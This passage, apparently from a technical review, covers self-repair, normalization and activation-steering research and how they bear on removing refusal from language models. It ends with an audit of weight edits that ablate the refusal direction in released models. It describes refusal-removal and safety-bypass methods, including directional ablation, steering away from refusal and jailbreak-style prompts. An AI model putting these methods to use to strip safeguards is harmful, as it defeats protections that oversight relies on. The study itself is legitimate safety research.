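Ablating an attention sublayer often made a later attention sublayer contribute more. It also made some late MLPs that had been lowering the favoured token's score lower it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, and was nearly all of it for ablations at layer 23 of 32.

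Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

### The share due to LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole sublayers on factual prompts. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, several of them on a million tokens. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds directly to the score of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in that score when the head is ablated and the change in the head's direct effect.

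They also derived how much the final norm contributes. Let S and S′ be the size of the final stream before and after the ablation, z the correct token's score and e the head's direct effect. If no later component responds, and whatever replaces the head's output has no direct effect of its own, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) z − (S/S′) e

With z = 10, e = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Normalization has offset 38% of the loss, although the stream became only 2% shorter. The offset is this large because the 2% applies to the token's whole score, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

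Under the growth law for random writes, removing one of 64 unit writes reduces the residual stream's norm by 0.8%, and removing one of 128 reduces it by 0.4%. Passive compensation for a single write should therefore be weaker in a deeper model. Real heads can have a larger effect because their writes often point partly along the stream. Rushing and Nanda describe a last-layer head whose removal reduced the norm by around 5%.

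In Pythia-160M, attention and the MLP in each layer read the same input, so only the final norm can respond to the removal of a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda ablated such a head in three ways and examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The residual stream became shorter on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on unrelated text. For another head, replacement with zeros could raise the correct token's score, although the head had been supporting that token. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three types of ablation changed the stream's length by similar amounts.

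Across many layers of several models, the norm offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because it covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects, and because Rushing and Nanda clipped each value to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, of which the norm supplies 0.3, then the norm offsets 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

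Much of the active compensation came from a few neurons. In Llama 7B, the most responsive of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation.

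### A graded intervention

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that ablation itself makes the results look irregular. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they set each one's activation to

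a(t) = m + t(a − m)

where a is its normal activation on the prompt and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two prompts of the pair. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one, and at t = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the opposite statement.

Conventional ablations correspond to arbitrary values of t. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so that m = 4. Setting it to zero gives t = −4 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and quadruples it, and t = 4 on the false statement, which quadruples the signal without reversing it. If the activations were 2 and −2, setting them to zero would give t = 0 on both. Setting a neuron to zero on many prompts therefore applies many different interventions.

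Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components supported the correct verdict as t changed. They studied 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, which they had chosen because the weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false". Between t = −1 and t = 1, each one's contribution was close to a straight line:

E(t) = E₀ + wt

The slope w was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81, and they count these as following the law. In 52 of those 68, the slope was negative. These "counterweights" oppose the core neurons in normal operation and oppose them less as the core signal weakens. The other 16 had positive slopes and pass the core signal on.

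One counterweight in Llama 3 8B, a neuron that suppresses the word "lie", has E₀ = −0.015 and w = −0.032. It normally lowers the margin of the correct answer by 0.047. At t = 0 it lowers the margin by 0.015, and at t = −1 it raises the margin by 0.017. Someone who compared only the normal effect with the effect at t = −1 might conclude that a dormant backup had switched on.

To test the law, they fitted each line at t = 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at t = 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the response's range. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have given a flat stretch followed by a rise, so the small error is good evidence against a switch. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because many smooth curves look straight over a short range. The responses also levelled off beyond t = −1.

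In this account compensation is still active, because later neurons change what they write, but they only respond to their input as they always do. The correction between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured in undisturbed models may be a related effect. Neurons also tended to respond more strongly the more closely their input weights matched what the core neuron writes (rank correlation 0.73). The same neurons responded in the base versions of the models, before any instruction or safety training.

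The four models include one with output norms:

| Model | Placement of norms | Directions tested | Following the law | Negative slope | Positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Input | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Input and output | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Input | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Input | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 |

Output norms evidently do not prevent this kind of compensation. Its size varied much more than its frequency. At t = −1 on true statements, a single counterweight supplied 31% of Gemma 2's remaining margin, while the one chosen for comparison in Llama 3 supplied 1.7%. The one in Qwen2.5 still counted against the correct answer. We can't tell from these figures whether the output norms contributed, because the comparison includes only one Gemma model and the families differ in several other ways.

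### Two estimates of the norm's share

Ahmad and colleagues also asked whether the final norm could explain the changes they measured. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, they recorded the size of the final stream on 50 pairs of statements, with and without the intervention. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's contribution by a positive number, so it cannot change the contribution's sign. It therefore cannot by itself explain the change in the main Qwen counterweight, which went from lowering the margin on true statements by 2.86 to raising it by 4.08 under the strongest intervention.

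They then calculated how much of the change in one prominent counterweight's contribution rescaling could explain at most in each model. The highest share was 4.5%, in Qwen at t = −7, which is far outside the normal range of activations. Within that range, the share was at most 0.6%. In half of the 12 cases they tabulated, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change.

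This looks like a contradiction of the earlier 30%, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Estimate of about 30% | Estimate of at most 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting the next token of ordinary text | Judging statements true or false |
| Component disturbed | One attention head | One or two MLP neurons |
| Intervention | Replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text | Moves the activation towards its value on the opposite statement |
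| Effect on the stream's length | Usually shortens it | Shortens or lengthens it |
| The norm's effect as a share of | The head's direct effect | The change in one later neuron's contribution |

The difference in the last row alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose an intervention shortens the final residual stream enough that normalization raises every contribution by 2%. If the correct token's score is 15 and the ablated head's direct effect is 1, the rescaling adds 0.3 to the score, which is 30% of the direct effect. If a later neuron's contribution goes from −1 to 1, the rescaling alone would move it from −1 to −1.02, a shift only 1% as large as the actual change and in the opposite direction.

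The estimates therefore do not conflict. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit does not cover deletion, which tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and that studies of deletion should still control for the norm. Their result does rule out rescaling as the cause of the responses in the later neurons they examined.

### An ablated head and its own layer's MLP

The final norm is not the only one that an ablation affects. In a model with input norms, each layer's MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so ablating a head also changes what the norm passes to that MLP. Khemais derives the resulting error in simple accounts of ablation. If h is the stream after attention and δ is the part of the head's write that the ablation removes, the MLP's output changes by

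Δ = MLP(Norm(h − δ)) − MLP(Norm(h))

Subtracting only δ omits this term. Δ is zero if the ablation affects only the MLP, because the MLP's input is then unchanged.

For a small δ, Δ is approximately −Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the norm and the MLP together. Halving δ halves this main term and quarters the upper bound on the approximation's error. The norm's part of J is proportional to its gain and inversely proportional to the size of the stream. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), calculates the bound from a model's weights. The bound grows at least as fast as the square of the largest gain, and as the square of δ's size relative to the stream. In principle, therefore, gain and δ's relative size both affect how an ablation interacts with the rest of its layer. But the bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature measured in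 small test networks, so it cannot be used to rank released models.

Khemais tested the theory on five four-layer transformers trained to look up values in short lists of symbols. A marker indicated whether to look up the displayed symbol directly or convert it to another symbol first. These networks have no final norm, so passive compensation at the output cannot occur. For each set of ablated components, Khemais compared the edited network's scores with a prediction that held the surviving components' outputs fixed. The interaction is the largest gap between the two.

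In the first 14 sets, the simplified model described the edited network well whenever the interaction was below 6.78 and badly whenever it was above 9.95, with no cases in between. This threshold failed to replicate when Khemais applied the same rule to all 39 possible sets. Nine sets broke the rule, and seven fell between 6.78 and 9.95.

A looser relationship did hold, in which the simplified model predicted the edited network's answers less often as the interaction grew. The rank correlation was −0.83 over the 39 sets and −0.85 over the 25 new ones. On a second task, with a smaller network, it was −0.90 over 15 sets, although Khemais had to relax the criterion for choosing components to get that many. The correlation supports the idea that these interactions make simple predictions fail, but all 39 sets come from only five networks.

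Ablating more components can reverse the result. In one network, editing a single head made the network convert symbols it should have read directly on 93% of test inputs. When Khemais also edited the MLP in the same layer, the network instead read symbols directly when it should have converted them, on 97.7% of test inputs.

Most refusal edits affect many layers at once, and the one-layer formula does not cover interactions between layers. In the small networks, Khemais measured a median interaction of 0.59 between layers and 0.31 within layers. The median total was only 0.30 because the two often partly cancelled, and Khemais found no rule that predicts when they cancel and when they add up. The gains and stream size at one layer therefore predict the effect of a multi-layer edit poorly.

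### What carries over to refusal

Refusal experiments usually remove a direction from the whole residual stream, not from the output of one component. If the ablation acts at every layer, later layers cannot restore the refusal direction r, because the edit removes whatever they write along it. Any active compensation must then use other directions. If the ablation acts at only one layer, later layers could rebuild r.

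The 30% figure overstates how much passive compensation at the final norm matters for refusal. This compensation changes the gaps between token scores but not their order, as in the calculation for ablation after the last layer. It therefore cannot turn a compliant answer back into a refusal if the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

Norms earlier in the model could have more influence. If the stream has cosine c with r, ablation multiplies its length by √(1 − c²), and the next input norm scales up what remains to compensate. The increase is 0.5% at c = 0.1 and 25% at c = 0.6. If refusal occupies several dimensions, the ones that survive ablation would reach the next sublayer stronger by that percentage.

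The placement of norms changes where this happens. In OLMo 2, the MLPs read the raw stream, so no input norm enlarges the remainder for them. But an output norm enlarges what remains of the heads' combined output, as it does after a weight edit. If two heads have perpendicular outputs of equal length and an edit removes one, an output norm with equal gains makes the other's contribution 41% longer before it reaches the stream. These effects follow from the block equations, but whether they noticeably affect refusal is an open question.

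The direct evidence on refusal suggests that compensation is often too weak to preserve the behaviour. In four models, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that ablating the refusal direction at every layer cut refusal from 92–99% to 2–6%, while ablating a random direction changed nothing. Other directions did not take over. Ablating the refusal direction only in late layers also eliminated refusal, so the models still relied on it close to their output. This result does not show whether later layers would rebuild the direction after an early ablation, because the late edit gave them no chance to.

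In other cases refusal changes form. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated parts of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B and sorted the answers into explicit refusals, deflections and everything else. On one group of prompts, explicit refusals fell from 65% to 40% while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Counting answers can't show whether later layers compensated for the edit or the edit missed whatever produces deflection.

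Young suggests that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusals after the same edit. This is plausible, especially since researchers have trained models to rebuild refusal after an ablation, but it remains a hypothesis for ordinary released models. The main measurements of self-repair come from next-token prediction, factual questions and synthetic tasks, where a single token determines the outcome, whereas a refusal can begin, soften or return over many tokens.

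No published study appears to compare self-repair after refusal ablation across norm placements. Such a study could run each edited model three times on the same text. The first run would hold the later layers' writes and all the norms' divisors at their unedited values. The second would let only the final norm's divisor change, and the third would hold none of these fixed. The difference between the first and second runs would measure the passive compensation at the output. The difference between the second and third would measure the later layers' response, including any part caused by the norms inside them.

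## Comparing steering strength across models and layers

The measurements of correction and self-repair mostly describe one model at a time. Testing whether architecture explains fragility requires applying the same edit to several models. With additive steering, an equivalent edit is hard to define because a value of α that barely affects one model can overwhelm another.

### Why one coefficient means different edits

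The effect of α depends on the length of the stream, which differs between models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a typical length of 519 in RWKV-6, a recurrent language model without attention, and 22 in a comparison transformer. An edit of length 10 therefore has a relative strength of 0.02 in RWKV-6 and 0.45 in the transformer.

Length also grows from layer to layer, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that standard methods handle length differently. Contrastive Activation Addition, the method behind several of the studies below, averages the difference between activations on paired examples of a behaviour and its opposite. It then gives the vectors for different behaviours equal lengths, but does not correct for differences between layers. An earlier method, Activation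 Addition, leaves each difference at its original length. A coefficient of 2 can therefore produce different edits at the same layer of the same model, depending on the method.

Yao and colleagues propose a test for such quantities. If a quantity can be altered by changing a model's weights without changing any of its outputs, it describes the particular weights, not the function they compute. The rescaling argument gives such a change for models with input norms, and α fails the test. So does any vulnerability score that grows with the scale of a model's starting vectors.

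There is less evidence about width. If the typical size of a coordinate stays the same, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so going from 4,096 to 8,192 makes it 41% longer. But released models of different widths usually differ in depth and training too, and their measured stream lengths do not increase consistently with model size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. As model size increased, both the stream and the unscaled steering vector got longer and then shorter again. The ratio of vector length to stream length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, so a coefficient of 1 was more than twice as strong in one model as in another from the same family.

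### Five units for one edit

Besides the raw coefficient and the relative strength α/‖x‖, researchers use a unit based on the model's own behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) set the length of their steering vector to the gap between the average activations for two opposite behaviours, measured along the steering direction. A coefficient of 1 therefore moves the residual stream by that gap.

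Angles give two more units, the angle through which the edit turns the stream and the cosine with r that the stream ends up with. Suppose the stream has cosine c with r. Its component along r is c‖x‖, and the rest of it has length √(1 − c²)‖x‖. Steering changes only the component along r, so reaching a new cosine c′ requires

α = ‖x‖ (c′√(1 − c²) / √(1 − c′²) − c)

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) gives this formula. Setting the final cosine c′ to 0 yields α = −c‖x‖, which is directional ablation, so both kinds of edit can be compared on one scale by their final cosine.

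To see how much the choice of unit matters, take two invented models. In model A the stream has length 100 and a cosine of 0.1 with r, and the gap between the two behaviours is 25. In model B the length is 400, the cosine 0.4 and the gap 40. An experimenter steers model A with α = 50 and wants to apply the same edit to model B:

| Unit | The edit in model A | Matching α in model B |
|---|---|---|
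| Raw coefficient | 50 | 50 |
| Fraction of the stream's length | 0.5 | 200 |
| Multiple of the class difference | 2 | 80 |
| Angle turned | 25° | 261 |
| Final cosine with r | 0.52 | 61 |

Rescaling the stream does not change strengths measured in the last four units, because it multiplies α, ‖x‖ and the gap by the same factor. The results in these units still differ by a factor of four. Model B's stream already points more towards r, so it needs only a small push to reach a cosine of 0.52 but a large one to turn by another 25 degrees. Its gap is also small compared with its stream, so a push of two gaps is relatively weak.

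Equal strength in any of these units does not guarantee an equal effect on behaviour. Wu and colleagues, who use relative strength themselves, note that two models can respond differently to steering of the same relative strength. A study of fragility needs to measure that difference in response, once the unit has removed the differences that come from scale.

A push expressed as a fraction also needs a stated denominator. In the transformer with a stream of length 22, the output of an attention sublayer had a typical length of 0.79. A push of "one quarter" is therefore 5.5 long if the denominator is the length of the stream, but only 0.2 long if it is the length of the sublayer's output.

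### Direction and length in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of direction and length in seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, one for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they computed a direction from 256 pairs of contrasting texts and steered at 75% of the model's depth.

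They first measured how much the stream's length varies at that layer across ten collections of text, ranging from news to code. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
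| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last prompt token, Gemma's stream lengths vary about six times as much as those of any other model, so the relative strength of an edit with a fixed α varies widely there. A Gemma stream one standard deviation below the mean length receives an edit 3.2 times as strong, relative to its length, as a stream one standard deviation above it, compared with about 1.2 times in Llama 3.1 8B. If each prompt has a sharp threshold for refusal, this variation would blur the thresholds more in Gemma's average response than in Llama's.

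However, Gemma's residual stream lengths vary the most only at some token positions. Across all prompt tokens, they vary the least of the seven models, because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an exceptionally long residual stream vector. Across generated tokens, the lengths in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B vary far more than Gemma's.

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that Gemma's variation is largely due to its output norms. They state this as fact in their appendix but did not test it, and Gemma is the only one of the seven models with output norms. The block equations do not obviously support the hypothesis. An output norm with equal gains fixes the length of every write, which should make the stream's length more regular. Unequal gains could bring the variation back, because a write's length would then depend on which coordinates it uses. Measuring the variation in OLMo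 2, which also has output norms, would help test the hypothesis.

In their second experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the concepts are encoded in the stream's direction or its length. They trained linear classifiers to recognize each concept from the full stream, from the stream scaled to length 1, and from its length alone. Scaling changed the accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers that used only length were 45% to 58% accurate, where 50% is chance. The results were similar in Gemma, although its classifiers were the weakest on every dataset, with 58% to 75% accuracy on the full stream. The stream's length can evidently vary widely without encoding the concept.

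The length of the residual stream vector did affect text quality. In the last of their four experiments, the researchers rotated each token's vector to a chosen cosine with the concept direction, multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The second column gives the relative strength of an additive edit that would produce the same cosine if the vector started at right angles to the concept direction.

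| Final cosine | Equivalent relative strength | Length × 0.9 | Length unchanged | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At the strongest setting, making the residual stream 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while scores for the steered concept changed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. Perplexity fell in all 70 repetitions of the comparison. But it was still 83.5 times its normal value, so the text remained badly damaged, and at the mildest setting the longer stream was slightly worse.

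All seven models have input norms, so the first sublayer after the edit receives the same input whether or not the stream is stretched. Stretching the stream by a factor of 1.2 has the same effect as keeping its length and shrinking every later write to 83% of its size. The benefit must therefore come from later layers having less influence on the result, as they would with a smaller residual multiplier s. Perhaps those layers' responses to a strongly distorted input cause much of the damage. This conflicts with the proposed explanation that a longer stream has more room for information other than the steered concept.

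The length of the residual stream matters in some forms of steering and hardly at all in others. Ordinary additive steering lengthens the stream, by 40% when an edit takes the cosine with the steering direction from 0 to 0.7. At equal angles, it did much less harm than steering that kept the length fixed. But when Aparin and Gaintseva used one coefficient for all tokens, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. Turning all tokens by the same angle, also at fixed length, did much more harm than using a fixed coefficient. One possible reason is that the first token's activation is long, so a fixed coefficient hardly turns it, while an equal rotation turns it as far as any other.

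The four concepts did not include refusal. The toxicity results come closest, but they concern the tone of a continuation rather than whether the model answers.

### Model size and family at equal relative strength

If larger models are harder to steer, their greater depth could be the reason. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported such a decline. They gave the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models questions with one refusing and one complying answer, then added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time. They fitted the largest effect, y, to the number of parameters in billions, n:

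y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42n)

The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model (32 layers), 0.09 for the middle one (40 layers) and 0.08 for the largest (80 layers), so almost all of the decline is between the first two. The exponential form has little support, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit three declining points very easily.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the additional computation in larger models drowns out the vector. But the decline may simply reflect how they set the vector's strength. They gave it the average length of the difference between refusing and complying activations, without scaling it to the stream. If this difference is a smaller share of the stream in the 13-billion-parameter model, the edit was weaker there to begin with. The twofold range in the Qwen3 family shows that such a gap is plausible. They also found that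 pushing away from refusal had a larger effect than pushing towards it. They attribute this to safety training, because a chat model trained to refuse most harmful requests has little room to refuse more.

Wu and colleagues directly tested whether a trend with model size remains when the units change. They examined 17 models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters, using directions for concepts such as Paris or freedom. They measured the effect of steering towards Paris, for example, as the rise in the log-probability of words like "Eiffel" relative to words like "Tokyo".

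The steering effect rose steadily across the five Qwen3 sizes when it was measured by the probability of a single token, using a raw coefficient and a fixed layer. The trend disappeared when the strength was made relative, and the layer and strength were chosen on one set of concepts and tested on another. The remaining slope was +0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Even the top of that interval would add about 3.3 between the smallest and largest models, while average effects ranged from 6.9 to 17.2.

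The rise appeared only with the combination of raw units, the crude measure and a fixed layer. With a better measure of the effect, even raw coefficients at a fixed layer gave no significant trend (+0.22, interval −0.02 to +0.62). The audit therefore shows that the procedure can produce an apparent effect of size. It does not show that correcting the units would remove the decline in Llama 2, which was in the opposite direction and concerned refusal.

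Model families still differed. Among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the average effect was 7.0 in Mistral's model, 11.0 in Llama 3.1, 13.2 in Qwen3 and 21.0 in Gemma 2. The larger Gemma 2 model reached 22.9, compared with 4.9 and 5.5 in Qwen3 and Mistral models of similar size. The largest effect, 29.4, was in Phi-3.5-mini, which has only input norms, so the high values in Gemma 2, which also has output norms, are weak evidence that output norms make a model easier to steer.

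The numbers also come from each model's own best setting rather than a common relative strength. The models are a mix of base and chat models. Gemma 2 compresses its token scores, which affects any measure based on log-probabilities.

An edit can also do more damage in a larger model. In the fixed-cosine experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama at a cosine of 0.7 and unchanged length had 453 times its normal perplexity, three times the average for all seven models. The angle was the same for every model, so the length of the residual stream cannot explain the difference. But the experiment included only one model of that size, and it differs from the others in width, depth and training.

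### Behaviour gained and capability lost

A fair comparison of fragility also has to account for how much an edit harms the model's capabilities, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does this when choosing the edit's strength. The study covers Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, Raj looked for the edit with the largest effect among those that kept the drop on each of three capability tests within a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He applied the limit to the pessimistic end of a confidence interval for the drop, then fixed the edit and tested it on new questions.

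The edits' average effect on behaviour barely changed on new questions. They raised the probability of the chosen answer, out of two, by an average of 0.125 when Raj selected them and 0.124 on the new questions. Capabilities held up less well. Under the 1-point budget, only 9 of 24 edits both kept their effect and stayed within the capability limit, compared with 40 of 55 under the 3-point budget and 43 of 56 under the 5-point budget.

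Mean gains on new questions were 0.168 in Llama 2 and 0.163 in Mistral, but 0.088 in Llama 3.1 and 0.081 in Qwen2.5. All four models have input norms only, 28 or 32 layers and similar widths, so norm placement cannot explain this twofold difference, and depth is an unlikely cause. Raj reports the relative strength of each edit but chose the edits separately for each model, so the gains don't show how the models would rank at the same strength.

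The damage gives better evidence on that question. Raj measured how much each edit worsened predictions on Wikipedia text, which the budgets did not protect, and compared this with the edit's relative strength. The linear correlation was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model, but fell to 0.63 when all four models were pooled. This suggests that the same relative strength did different amounts of damage in different models. Relative strength still ranked the edits by damage quite well overall, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.82. Raj likewise concludes that researchers still need to choose settings for each model when they state strength relative to the stream.

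When the models wrote free answers, steering towards refusal and steering away from it both lowered the refusal score, although Raj had chosen the edits for their opposite effects on two-choice questions. A judge rated refusal at 2.62 out of 4 without steering, 2.25 with steering away from refusal and 2.51 with steering towards it. The Llama 2 scaling study used only two-choice questions, so its results may not carry over to free answers either.

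### Where in a model steering works best

Steering usually has a strong effect in only part of a model, and the position of that part differs between model families. Researchers state this position as a fraction of depth, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last, so that they can compare models with different numbers of layers.

| Study | Models | Behaviour measured | Most effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
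| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, three sizes | Refusal, two-choice questions | About 0.4 |
| Raj | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral | Seven behaviours, two-choice questions | 0.35–0.52 |
| Raj | Qwen2.5 | Seven behaviours, two-choice questions | 0.63–0.70 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty and compassion, free answers | 0.33–0.36 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, five sizes | Probability of concept words | About 0.8 |

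The Llama results agree well, given how much the studies differ in behaviour, measure and model size. In Llama 2, the best place to edit stayed near 0.4 of the model's depth while the number of layers rose from 32 to 80. This stable fraction better fits the idea that models of different depths go through similar processing stages at similar proportions of their depth. If only the number of layers that could undo the edit mattered, the best place would be expected to move proportionally later in the deepest model.

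Qwen models respond best to edits at later layers, but of the two results that show this, the one for Qwen2.5 is stronger. The other result, a depth of 0.8, comes from a search that tried only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the best layer was the deepest one tried. The search's measure also favours late layers, because an edit near the end of a model can directly raise the probability of particular words, as in the exact calculation for the last layer, without affecting any earlier decision. The Qwen2.5 result has neither problem, and it comes from the same procedure as the results for the three other models in that study. Norm placement can't explain it, since all four models have only input norms.

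These searches don't establish how much of the pattern comes from edit strength. Raj's first pass used a coefficient of 1 or −1 at every layer, in units of the average class difference. Layers where that difference is large relative to the residual stream therefore received stronger edits, which could make them look more responsive. The next pass tried several strengths, but only at layers near the best one from the first pass.

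A separate experiment in the same study held relative strength at 0.20 across seven depths. Raj steered along one behaviour's direction and measured the change in the other six. Averaged over the four models, the change was 0.036 near a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Depth therefore affects these side effects even when relative strength is fixed, but the experiment does not show the same for the behaviour an edit is meant to change.

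### The summed stream and the sublayer outputs in RWKV-6

The most extreme reported effect of location is in RWKV-6. Each layer of this model replaces attention and the MLP with sublayers called time-mix and channel-mix, which also add their outputs to the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan gave the model 40 harmful requests in a form designed to bypass its safety training, and it answered 47.5% of them harmfully. They then pushed activations towards refusal at three places, using a direction estimated separately at each, and repeated the test with random directions.

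| Place of the edit | Typical length there | Push, as a fraction of that length | Length of the push | Harmful answers, refusal direction | Harmful answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed stream | 519 | 4 | 2,076 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Time-mix output | 27 | 0.25 | 7 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Channel-mix output | 54 | 0.25 | 14 | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The push to the stream was about 300 times as long as the push to the time-mix output, yet it had no effect, and the text stayed coherent. A lack of strength therefore cannot explain the result. The direction apparently cannot explain it either, because weaker pushes to the stream along the direction estimated at the time-mix output also had no effect. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the location of an edit matters in addition to its scale.

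The controls at the sublayer outputs are harder to interpret. At the time-mix output, the random direction had a large opposite effect, so the site is sensitive to almost any disturbance. At the channel-mix output, the refusal direction left 3 harmful answers out of 40 and the random direction left 6, too small a difference to show that the choice of direction mattered.

The results were different in Mistral 7B and in Falcon-Mamba, another model without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan kept the direction and absolute length of the push constant and changed only where they applied it. In Falcon-Mamba, 6% of answers were harmful at both locations. In Mistral, 15% were harmful with the push at the sublayer output and 23% with it in the summed stream, a difference within the margin of error. The rates depended instead on where they had estimated the direction. With a direction estimated in the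 stream and a push of the same length, the rates were 100% in Falcon-Mamba and 48% in Mistral. However, much of the text in such cases was broken, and the judge often counted broken text as harmful. At lower strengths, directions estimated in the stream could also work.

These two models add the channel-mix output directly to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output is the same as adding it to the sum. Adding the vector to the time-mix output differs only in that the channel-mix sublayer of the same layer also reads the edited stream. If the direction, length and layers are the same, the location can make little difference unless that extra sublayer has a large effect on the result.

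It is also puzzling that such a large edit did not change the harmful-answer rate. RWKV-6 normalizes the input to each sublayer, and adding a vector four times as long as the residual stream, at right angles to it, turns the stream by 76 degrees. Later layers could be unaffected only if they depended almost entirely on the small component left in the original direction. The rate would also stay at exactly 47.5% if the edit had failed to reach those layers. The result comes from a single released model and needs replication, ideally with the same vector added at all three places.

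## Audits of refusal removal in released models

Young permanently edited models with and without output norms, then measured how often they refused harmful requests in free-form answers. The results are the most direct evidence so far on whether norm placement is related to how easily refusal can be removed, because most models in the steering comparisons have only input norms, and many of those tests used two-choice questions or concepts other than refusal. However, the models Young edited also differ in many other ways.

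### Design of the audit

Young took an older and a newer release from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), all with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Young added a fifth pair, of smaller Qwen models, and also used it to estimate how much the results vary from run to run.

Each main model received four kinds of weight edit. The plain edit removes the difference-in-means direction r, and two others refine which directions are removed or how. The fourth is more flexible because it changes the output of each edited matrix without assuming that refusal lies along any direction.

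For each edit, an automated search tried many versions on a separate set of prompts. Young considered only versions that kept the model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's, and selected the one that left the fewest refusals.

The selected models then responded to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets, and the other 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection Young compiled. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify such responses, identified the refusals.

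### Refusal left after the plain edit

| Model | Placement of norms | Layers | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Input and output | 46 | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Input and output | 60 | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Output | 64 | 83.2% | 33.5% |
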